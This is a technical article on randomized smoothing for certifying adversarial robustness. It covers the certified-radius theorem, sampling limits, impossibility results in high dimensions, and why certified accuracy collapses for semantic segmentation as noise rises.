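# Noise level and certified accuracy in randomized smoothing, and the limits on certifying image segmentation

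## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no small change to an input can alter a model's answer. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs a neural network on each copy and takes a vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a distance by which the input can be changed without changing the winner. The method works with any network and has become a leading way to get such guarantees for large image classifiers.

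Randomized smoothing certifies whole-image labels tolerably well but does much worse on semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), doubling the standard deviation of the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 67% to 57%. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports the same change on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The share of pixels with a correct and guaranteed label fell from 88% to 34%, and the share on which the method declined to answer rose from 11% to 40%. The comparison is a little unfair to segmentation, because Cohen and colleagues retrained their network for each noise level, while Fischer and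 colleagues kept one they had trained at 0.25. Still, the gap is large enough that we need to explain why the method loses so much more accuracy when every pixel needs its own guarantee.

### Attacks and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small to see, that an attacker chooses to make a model answer wrongly. Segmentation models are very vulnerable to such changes. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard Cityscapes model that labelled 95.3% of pixels correctly. Their attack reduced that figure to 0.0% by changing each colour value by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual 0–255 scale.

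That attack limits the largest change to any one value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives guarantees in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. This is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as points in a space with one dimension per value. Cohen and colleagues calculate that with colour values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to ten pixels, or 8 steps to a thousand pixels. On a big image, even tiny changes can exceed that limit. A one-step change to every value of a full Cityscapes frame (1024 × 2048 pixels in three colours) has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.8, far outside a guarantee that extends to 0.17. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that even for classifiers, certified distances are typically smaller than the perturbations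 people fail to notice.

Certificates cover little, but the alternative is to judge a defence by attacking it, and the result then depends on how good the attack is. Matyasko and colleagues ran several attacks on the same model, which had been trained on adversarial examples to harden it. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 12/255. A plain older attack left 53.1% of pixels correct, while theirs left 30.7%. Weak early attacks had persuaded some researchers that segmentation models were naturally more robust than classifiers. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that evaluations using existing attacks severely overestimated robustness, and that some of the supposedly hardened models had none at all. Classifier defences have failed in the same way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial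 Examples* reports that attackers defeated ten detection methods, seven of the nine defences at one 2018 conference and thirteen further defences from 2018 to 2020 by adapting to them.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's answer at one particular input. It holds against any attack method, including those not yet invented, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found no such perturbation. It does not cover changes outside its premises. Rotating an image, for instance, usually moves it far beyond a small ℓ2 distance.

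### The smoothed model and its radius

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary network, the base model f, into a smoothed model, g. The smoothed model returns the class f gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the input. The noise level, σ, is the same for all inputs. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, while the certified distances at that noise level stay below 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random changes as drowning out the small malicious one.

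Their theorem makes this exact. Suppose that, under the noise, f returns some class A with probability at least pA and returns each other class with probability at most pB, where pA is no smaller than pB. Then g returns A for every perturbed version of the input whose ℓ2 distance from the original is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. The theorem holds regardless of how f is built or trained, and Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from those two probabilities alone.

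Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability p and returns the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that share of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

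Most work uses a shorter form. The votes that do not go to A could at worst all go to a single rival, so 1 − pA is always a safe value for pB. The normal curve is symmetric, which makes Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equal to −Φ⁻¹(p), and the formula collapses to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the top-class probability, or in practice a lower bound on it. The shortcut costs little, because Cohen and colleagues observed that the leftover votes usually do go to one runner-up. It gives a positive radius only when p is above one half. For two noise levels and two values of p, the radii are:

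| Noise level | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

Doubling σ doubles the radius in each column, where p is fixed, but in practice p falls as σ rises because more noise hides more of the image and the base model errs more often. If raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p from 0.95 to 0.75, the radius shrinks from 0.41 to 0.34, and if p falls to 0.5, there is no certificate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class. This trade-off also depends on training. The theorem still applies to a network trained without noisy images, but its votes are spread across classes, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that its certified accuracy drops sharply. Researchers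 therefore usually train the base model on noisy images.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, because that would mean averaging over every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, using two procedures that each have a small failure probability α, which they mostly set to 0.001.

PREDICT returns a label but no radius. It runs the base model on n noisy copies of the input, counts the votes and finds the two leading classes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split as lopsided as the one between those two. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains and gives no label. The chance that it returns a class other than the one predicted by the smoothed model g is at most α. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with n = 100, 4% with n = 1,000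 and 1% with n = 10,000. Most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g misclassified.

CERTIFY also returns a radius, and needs far more samples:

1. Run the base model on a small first batch of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and take the class with the most votes as a guess at A.
2. Run it on a fresh and much larger batch (100,000) and count how often it returns the guessed class.
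3. Turn that count into a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence bound for a proportion.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If not, abstain.

The second batch must use new samples because the class that led in the first batch may have led by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the estimate of p upward. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class will have less than half of the true vote, so the procedure will almost always abstain rather than certify it.

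The radius depends on the size of the second batch. Suppose the guessed class wins 75,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.25. The lower bound is then about 0.746 and the radius 0.165, just short of the 0.169 that a true p of 0.75 would give. With 75 votes out of 100, the bound is only about 0.60 and the radius drops to 0.06. But the larger batch is slow to process. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that all 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours at that rate.

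The theorem is exact, but CERTIFY relies on sampling, so any radius it returns has a chance of up to α of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to g, which nobody can run directly. An attacker who stays just inside the radius cannot change g's answer but can bring the vote close to a tie, and PREDICT will then abstain much of the time.

### Scoring a label for every pixel

A Cityscapes frame has about 2.1 million pixels, and the benchmark scores them in 19 classes. Smoothing extends to segmentation by using one set of noisy copies for the whole image and counting the votes separately for each pixel. SegCertify, an algorithm by Fischer and colleagues, certifies a pixel only if it can show that the pixel's p exceeds a preset threshold, and otherwise abstains.

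The basic score is per-pixel accuracy, the share of pixels whose predicted class matches the true one. On unattacked images, this is called clean accuracy. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) define a worst-case counterpart as the lowest accuracy that any perturbation up to a given size could cause on an image. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so researchers compute a lower bound instead.

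Certified accuracy is one such bound. For a classifier, certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the right class with a radius of at least r. For segmentation, it is the share of pixels whose label is both right and certified, so an abstained pixel counts as wrong. The bound can be pessimistic because a real attacker would have to make all the uncertified pixels wrong with a single perturbation.

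How much abstention lowers certified accuracy depends on which pixels it affects. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify abstained on 11% of Cityscapes pixels, but its certified accuracy of 88% was only three percentage points below the same base model's accuracy without smoothing. Fischer and colleagues conclude that it abstained mostly on pixels that the model would have got wrong or that belong to classes the benchmark ignores. In their example image, the abstentions are concentrated where several classes meet.

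Abstentions affect mean IoU (intersection over union) differently from accuracy. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both truly belong to it and are assigned to it by the model, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. Averaging over classes gives small classes like traffic signs the same weight as road. Fischer and colleagues compute the ratio separately for every image and class before averaging, so their figures are not interchangeable with scores that pool the pixels of the whole test set. They also leave "abstain" out of the list of classes, so abstaining on a wrongly labeled pixel can raise mean IoU, though it can never raise accuracy. Suppose a class truly covers 100 pixels, and the model assigns it 80 of those plus 10 others. The score is 80/110, or 0.73. If the model abstains on the 10 stray pixels, the score rises to 80/100, or 0.80. This effect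 probably helps explain why, at σ = 0.25, mean IoU rose from 0.57 for the base model to 0.59 for the certified one while accuracy fell.

### A stable label can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that a label will not change, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. This classifier is useless, yet every input gets a certificate with radius 0.17 at σ = 0.25.

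Ordinary models produce stable mistakes too. In the ImageNet test of PREDICT with 10,000 samples, the procedure returned the smoothed model's actual prediction on about 99% of images, but on 30% of all images that prediction was the wrong class. For segmentation, the share of stable mistakes seems to grow with the noise. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify labelled 88% of pixels correctly and abstained on 11%, which together cover nearly the whole image. At σ = 0.5, it labelled 34% correctly and abstained on 40%, which leaves roughly a quarter of the pixels with a wrong certified label. (The exact figure depends on how pixels in unused classes enter each count.) So abstention explains only part of the drop in certified accuracy. Under heavy noise the base model also gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, which more sampling cannot fix.

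Certified accuracy excludes stable but wrong predictions because a benchmark includes the true labels. A system in use has no such labels. Cullen and colleagues argue that this makes certificates a weaker security measure than they sound, since an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified for the wrong class. They grant that the guarantee helps in one case, when the attacker's ℓ2 budget is known to be smaller than the certified radius. The perturbation then cannot have changed the prediction, although the prediction may already have been wrong on the original image.

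## What the mathematics proves about noise, radius and accuracy

Raising the noise level σ increases the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) only if p does not fall too much. For a linear classifier, the simplest kind of model, p falls by exactly enough to cancel the increase in σ, so the radius is the same at every noise level. A linear classifier is also the worst case in the proof of the theorem.

### The worst case is a flat boundary

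In the two-class case, with classes A and B, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x. Noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. The base model f returns A on a share p of the first cloud. The smoothed model still returns A after the attack if f returns A on more than half of the second cloud. The theorem assumes only that f returns A on a share p of the first cloud, so proving it requires finding the function that meets this condition and returns A least often on the second.

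Cohen and colleagues find the worst function with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's grows exponentially in the direction of δ and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. The worst function assigns label A where this ratio is lowest, because labels there add the least to the second share relative to what they add to the first. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

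The rest is arithmetic. The half-space holds a share p of the first cloud, so its boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 length of δ, and leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A's worst-case share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, for example, the radius is 0.41. A perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce A's share to 0.80 at worst, and one of length 0.41 can reduce it to 0.50. The number of pixels doesn't affect the calculation, because only the position along δ matters.

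The same argument shows that the formula can't be improved without more information about f. The half-space function is itself a possible base model with top-class probability p, and some perturbation slightly longer than R changes its smoothed prediction. Any rule that gave a larger radius from p and σ alone would therefore be wrong for that model. A particular network with the same p may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees.

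### A flat boundary has no trade-off

Now suppose that f really does have a flat boundary, at distance D from the input. The noise stays on the right side of it with probability p = Φ(D/σ), and therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D.

For a two-class linear model, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not depend on the noise level, because doubling σ halves Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that smoothing such a model leaves all its predictions unchanged. Noise therefore neither adds robustness nor reduces accuracy here, and the certified radius is the input's distance from the original model's decision boundary.

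The trade-off must come from something this example leaves out, and there are two candidates. One is sampling, which makes very low noise levels useless for certifying large radii. The other is the shape of real class regions, which makes high noise levels damaging to accuracy.

### Sampling caps the radius at a multiple of σ

CERTIFY computes a lower bound on p from the votes on n noisy copies. Even if all n votes are for A, the true p could be a little below 1. The best lower bound is then α^(1/n), the value of p at which n unanimous votes would occur with probability exactly α. The largest radius that n samples can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a model that returns A everywhere.

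For α = 0.001, this cap is 1.50σ with 100 samples, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. A million samples would raise it only to 4.35σ, a 14% gain for ten times the computation. For a flat boundary at distance 1, noise at σ = 0.1 would give a unanimous vote, but 100,000 samples would certify a radius of only 0.38. Certifying close to the full distance with that many samples takes a σ of at least 0.26.

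The cap shows up in real results as a cliff. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of images at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, and none at radius 1.0. The cap at that noise level is 0.95. (Certifying many pixels at once lowers it further, because each pixel then needs a stricter α.)

### Noise erases narrow regions

High noise does its damage where a class region is narrow or curved. The simplest case is a slab, a region between two parallel flat boundaries. Put the input in the middle of a slab of half-width 0.5, with one other class on both sides. The noise can now leave the region in two directions, so

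p = 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1.

The table compares this slab with a single flat boundary at the same distance. The radii use the true p, subject to the cap for 100,000 samples at α = 0.001.

| σ | Flat boundary: p | Flat boundary: R | Slab: p | Slab: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | above 0.9999 | 0.38 | above 0.9999 | 0.38 |
| 0.15 | 0.9996 | 0.50 | 0.9991 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.50 | 0.954 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.841 | 0.50 | 0.683 | 0.24 |
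| 0.74 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.00 |

At σ = 0.1 the cap limits both radii, so the two columns agree. The slab's radius peaks near σ = 0.15 and then falls, while the flat boundary's radius stays at 0.50. A real batch of 100,000 samples would give the slab a radius of about 0.46 at its peak, because the confidence bound is below the true p. The slab illustrates the trade-off, and its best noise level depends on its width. A slab half as wide would do best at about half the noise.

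When σ is about 0.74, half of the noisy copies of an input at the slab's centre fall outside the slab. Above that value, the smoothed model returns the outside class everywhere, even at the centre. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show how loose a certificate can be. Just above the threshold, no perturbation of any size can change the smoothed prediction, yet the formula gives a radius close to zero. If the input really belongs to the slab's class, the prediction is also a stable mistake that no perturbation can correct. If each side of the slab had a different class, the votes would split three ways and the slab's class would keep winning at the centre until σ reached about 1.16, although the short formula would still stop certifying it at 0.74.

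Much of the radius is lost because the certificate is loose, not because the smoothed model is fragile. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed model returns the slab's class up to 0.47 from the centre, about twice the certified radius of 0.24. The formula cannot give more than 0.24 because a single flat boundary at that distance would also produce p = 0.683.

A slab is narrow in only one direction, but a class region in an image space with thousands of dimensions can be narrow in many. If the region has the same half-width of 0.5 in k perpendicular directions, p is the slab's value raised to the power k. At σ = 0.25, ten such directions reduce p from 0.95 to 0.63 and the radius from 0.42 to 0.08. With fifteen, p falls below 0.5 and the class loses its majority. Real decision regions are not boxes, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly p and the radius can fall as the number of narrow directions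 grows.

### The impossibility results of 2020

Three papers in 2020 proved limits on what smoothing can certify in high dimensions. They mainly concern the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one value. Changing all d values of an image by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. With Gaussian noise, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius therefore scales as σ/√d. It was an open question whether another kind of noise could certify a larger radius.

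*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that no symmetric, continuous distribution can improve on that rate when the noise for each value is drawn from it independently. The proof uses a model whose output depends only on the sum of all the values. Independent noise of standard deviation σ moves the sum by about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves it by εd, which matches the noise once ε reaches σ/√d. The sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term, so changing the distribution gains little. For the norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, written ℓq, the rate is σ/d^(1/2 − 1/q), which does not depend on d when q = 2.

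This left open the possibility that some other kind of noise would disrupt the base model less and so give a higher p. Kumar and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models under several kinds of noise and found that p depended on the variance and hardly at all on the shape of the distribution.

If the radius is fixed instead, the same limit forces the noise to grow. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if a noise distribution certifies a given ℓ∞ radius for every possible base model, its variance on at least 99% of pixels must grow in proportion to d. Shifting such noise by any allowed perturbation must leave its distribution nearly unchanged, or some base model could distinguish the shifted noise from the original. Pixel values have a fixed range, so on a large enough image the noise must overwhelm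 the content. For example, the one-step change to a full Cityscapes frame has an ℓ2 norm of 9.8. At p = 0.75, a guarantee against it requires σ = 14.6, nearly fifteen times the range from black to white.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved the broadest version in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, which even allows the noise to vary from one input to the next. Their result covers any smoothing scheme that uses only the top-class probability and meets two conditions. A confident prediction must survive any perturbation up to some size, and two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart must remain distinguishable after the noise. The second condition rules out noise so wide that the smoothed model returns the same class everywhere. For any such scheme, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

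These results do not prove that ℓ2 certificates get worse as images get larger. In Blum and colleagues' result, the required noise per pixel grows with d only when q > 2. Yang and colleagues' ℓ2 bound does not depend on d. It rules out an ℓ2 radius that keeps growing with d while the distance between distinguishable inputs stays the same, which is a much weaker restriction.

A 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times a quantile of the noise's length. The length of Gaussian noise grows as σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ, which is looser than the 3.81σ that sampling already imposes. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes the theorem and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. That would hold only if the total length of the noise had to stay fixed as images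 grew.

Segmentation researchers have sometimes read more into these theorems than they contain. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) cites them to explain why noise reduces accuracy, and suggests that a denoiser mitigates the limits they prove by reconstructing what the noise destroyed. But a limit on ℓ∞ radii cannot explain why segmentation collapses at ℓ2 radii of 0.17 to 0.34. A denoiser followed by a segmentation network is also a base model, so any bound that covers all base models covers the combination. A denoiser may help by raising p, but it does not change the radius that a given p certifies.

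### Certificates that use more information

The impossibility results and the tightness of the formula both assume that the certificate uses only class probabilities at one point. A certificate that uses more information about the model can give a larger radius for the same smoothed prediction.

The most direct addition is the gradient, which measures how fast the vote changes as the input moves. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) narrowed the search for the worst case from all functions with the right p to those that also have the right gradient. At the slab's centre the gradient is zero, because moving either way lowers the vote equally. A single flat boundary, the old worst case, would give a steep gradient, so it is ruled out. The worst function that matches both p and the gradient is the slab itself, so at σ = 0.5 the certificate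 would rise from 0.24 to the true value of 0.47. If the model's boundary is flat, the gradient adds nothing to the ℓ2 radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the class probabilities under Gaussian noise are so smooth that all their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere. In principle, a certificate with access to every derivative would therefore be exact for two classes, and the 2020 limits do not apply to it. But even the first derivative is hard to estimate by sampling, and they had to design special estimators for it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method gave large gains for the ℓ1 norm and for attacks on a single colour channel, but only small gains for general ℓ2 attacks.

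In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) attribute the limits to certificates that ignore the boundary's curvature. They analysed noise spread uniformly over a ball, with cone-shaped class regions. For a sharp enough cone in high dimension, the usual certificate guarantees almost nothing even though the smoothed prediction is almost perfectly safe. They also showed that if p rises when the ball of noise gets slightly larger, the standard certificate for that noise must be too small. Nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images met this condition, which suggests that the problem is common in trained networks.

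They address this by probing the base model with several noise distributions to compute the certificate, while keeping the original noise for prediction. Accuracy stays the same, and with enough distributions the certificate can be made arbitrarily close to exact. But their proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with dimension, unless something is already known about the shape of the boundary. It therefore does not yet give a usable method for images with millions of values. Yang and colleagues mention a more practical algorithm that uses extra information about the base model, but it was about 100 times slower than the standard calculation.

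Another idea is to discard noisy copies that fall outside the set of plausible inputs, or on which the model is unsure, and count only the remaining votes. Applying the usual radius formula to those votes can give a radius that is too large. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The filter keeps only copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and copies above 1, which vote for class 1. From an input at −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the winning class changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The theorem applies to the share of all copies that survive and vote for a class. The share among survivors also depends on how many copies survive, which changes as the input moves.

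This mistake has occurred in published code. Khilji and colleagues examined a released CIFAR-10 model that ignores copies on which its confidence is 0.9 or less. The model's own calculation certified 60% of test images at radius 0.5, while a valid calculation for the same filtered model certified 32%. They confirmed 12 cases in a set of 128 images where a perturbation inside the stated radius changed the label. The usual formula remains valid when the retained copies form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other filters, a bound on the spread of the retained copies can sometimes recover part of the radius. But smoothing without a filter certified more images in both of the study's image experiments, 39% against 32% in the case above.

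A certificate does not change the smoothed model's predictions, however much information it uses. In the slab at σ = 0.8, the smoothed model returns the wrong class, so a certificate that uses more information cannot correct the error.

### Why larger images tolerate more noise

High dimension helps in one respect. A photograph at higher resolution records the same scene with more pixels, and neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, so averaging them removes noise and keeps the content. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a hummingbird image with added noise at σ = 0.5, which is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels and hard to recognise at 56 × 56.

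They also prove an exact version. A classifier smoothed at noise level σ for small images can be adapted to images with twice as many pixels per side by adding noise at 2σ, averaging each 2 × 2 block and passing the result to the original base model. The average of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation, so the base model still receives noise at level σ. The value of p is therefore unchanged, and the certified radius doubles with the noise level. The same visible change to the scene now covers four times as many pixels, so its ℓ2 norm also doubles. In visual terms, the guarantee is no stronger or weaker than before.

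To test how far this holds, Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and trained a separate model for each size. At a fixed σ of 0.12, p rose with resolution by enough to cancel the predicted shrinkage of the certified radius in norms above ℓ2. They call this an artificial scenario, since people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that low-resolution images cannot support. ImageNet has 49 times as many values per image as CIFAR-10, but its typical ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.25 was not substantially larger. Extra pixels help when they are redundant, and a harder task leaves fewer of them redundant.

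Segmentation is such a task, although no theorem covers this step and the reasoning here is an inference from the averaging argument. A whole-image classifier can pool evidence from the entire picture, while the label for one pixel depends on evidence about that location. If a segmentation model averaged each 2 × 2 block and gave the block one label, blocks in the middle of a road would lose no accuracy, but any block that straddles an edge would get at least one of its four pixels wrong. More noise requires larger blocks, which widen the band of unreliable pixels along every edge.

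As a rough calculation, suppose that two grey surfaces differ in brightness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the model must identify which of them a pixel belongs to with p = 0.95. At σ = 0.25, it has to average about 17 pixels from the same surface, roughly a 4 × 4 block. At σ = 0.5, it needs about 68, or 8 × 8. A stretch of road easily contains that many, but a distant traffic sign may not. A pole three pixels wide has that many only along its length, so the model has to locate the pole before it can choose which pixels to average.

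Real networks do better than block averages because they also learn that poles are straight and that cars stand on roads, so they can infer a label from context even where the local evidence is poor. Context is less useful for locating the exact edge of an object. A small change to the image can also move the apparent edge by a pixel or two, so the input lies close to the decision boundary for pixels near the edge. In the flat-boundary example, a small D gives a small R at every noise level, so more noise would add little radius for these pixels even if the network could still label them correctly.

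## Experiments on image classifiers: measuring and loosening the trade-off

Experiments on whole-image classifiers show how much accuracy the noise costs when a model can draw on the entire picture. Cohen and colleagues trained an ImageNet network for each of three noise levels (0.25, 0.50 and 1.00) and certified 500 test images with each. These are their best results at four radii, with the clean accuracy of the model that achieved them:

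| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(Their own summary pairs radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50. This looks like a misprint, because their full results give 0% there for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00.)

No single model achieves all the accuracies in the table. The network needed for guarantees at radius 3.0 labels only 44% of unattacked images correctly. Even at σ = 0.25, about a quarter of the correctly labelled images were not certified at radius 0.5. With 500 images, each percentage has a standard error of up to two points, so small differences mean little.

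### Why the curves cross

Plotting certified accuracy against radius gives one falling curve for each noise level. The curves cross, so no noise level is best at every radius. The pattern is clearest on CIFAR-10, where Cohen and colleagues certified the whole test set. Certified accuracy, in per cent, was:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
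| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The crossings follow from the radius formula. An image has a certified radius of at least r only if its top-class probability is at least Φ(r/σ). A radius of 0.75 requires a probability of at least 99.9% at σ = 0.25, 93% at σ = 0.5 and 77% at σ = 1. The low-noise model labels more images correctly, but few of them reach 99.9%. The high-noise model's certified accuracy starts lower but falls more slowly as the radius grows.

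Each curve finally drops to zero at the sampling cap, the largest radius that the number of noise samples allows the method to certify. On CIFAR-10, the σ = 0.25 curve falls below the σ = 0.50 curve near radius 0.5, well before the σ = 0.25 cap of 0.95. The cap matters more on ImageNet, where the σ = 0.50 model still leads the σ = 1.00 model at radius 1.5, with certified accuracy of 29% against 26%, and then falls to zero at its cap of 1.90.

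### Wrong answers and abstentions

The accuracies at radius 0 count an abstention as an error. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) separate the two for models that they certified with Cohen and colleagues' procedure:

| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
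| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

The caption does not name the dataset, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10, because every accuracy is within about two points of the CIFAR-10 figures above.

Accuracy fell by 34 points from the lowest noise level to the highest. Abstentions account for 25 of those points and wrong labels for 9. Many of the abstentions probably come from the short form of the radius formula, which requires the winning class to have more than half the vote. Heavy noise spreads votes over many classes. If the right class gets 45% of the vote at σ = 1 and the runner-up gets 20%, the smoothed model predicts correctly, but CERTIFY abstains. The longer formula, with its separate bound on the runner-up, would give a radius of 0.36.

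For this reason, Súkeník and colleagues suggest estimating the runner-up's share or drawing more samples to decide the label. Some of the abstentions would still become wrong answers. The table shows only that the smoothed model's real accuracy at σ = 1.00 is between 47% and 76%. Part of the reported loss of accuracy from noise therefore comes from the certification procedure, and a better procedure could recover it without changing the network.

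### Class regions shrink under noise

Wrong answers also become more common, more so for some classes than others. The slab example showed that noise can erase a narrow region, and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for any class with a bounded region in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. A region that fits inside a ball of radius B vanishes from the smoothed model once σ reaches B√(K/d), where K is the number of classes and d the number of input values. The noise has a length of about σ√d, so at high σ almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 3,072 input values, a region inside a ball of radius 10 is gone by σ = 0.57. The space a class loses goes to another class, usually one with an unbounded region.

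Mohapatra and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks at seven noise levels and used the same level for prediction. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% on the worst class (cats) and 92% on the best (automobiles). At σ = 1.00, overall accuracy was 47%, but accuracy was only 22% on cats and 68% on ships, now the best class.

Among correctly classified images, the average certified radius rose with each increase in σ, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 0.80 at σ = 0.50 and 1.80 at σ = 3.00. The average over all test images, which counts each wrong answer as a radius of zero, rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.50, was almost the same at σ = 1.00 (0.50), and then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.00.

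The second average is the first multiplied by the model's accuracy, so the two figures for σ = 3.00 imply that the model got only about 18% of images right. It would look like the most robust of the seven models if we counted only its correct answers. Selection probably also explains some of the rise, since the images a model still classifies correctly under heavy noise are the easy ones. Even for those images, the radius grew more slowly than the noise, falling from 2.8σ at the lowest noise level to 0.6σ at the highest.

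Training on noisy images does not necessarily remove the imbalance. Mohapatra and colleagues built a two-class toy dataset, scaled to run from 0 to 1, on which the best possible noise-trained classifier favours one class almost completely from about σ = 0.7. Ordinary training minimises the average error on individual noisy copies, but the smoothed model's accuracy depends on which class wins the vote across each image's copies, and the two goals can conflict.

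### Training noise and prediction noise

Most experiments raise the training noise and σ together, so it is unclear which one lowers accuracy. Three sets of experiments vary them one at a time.

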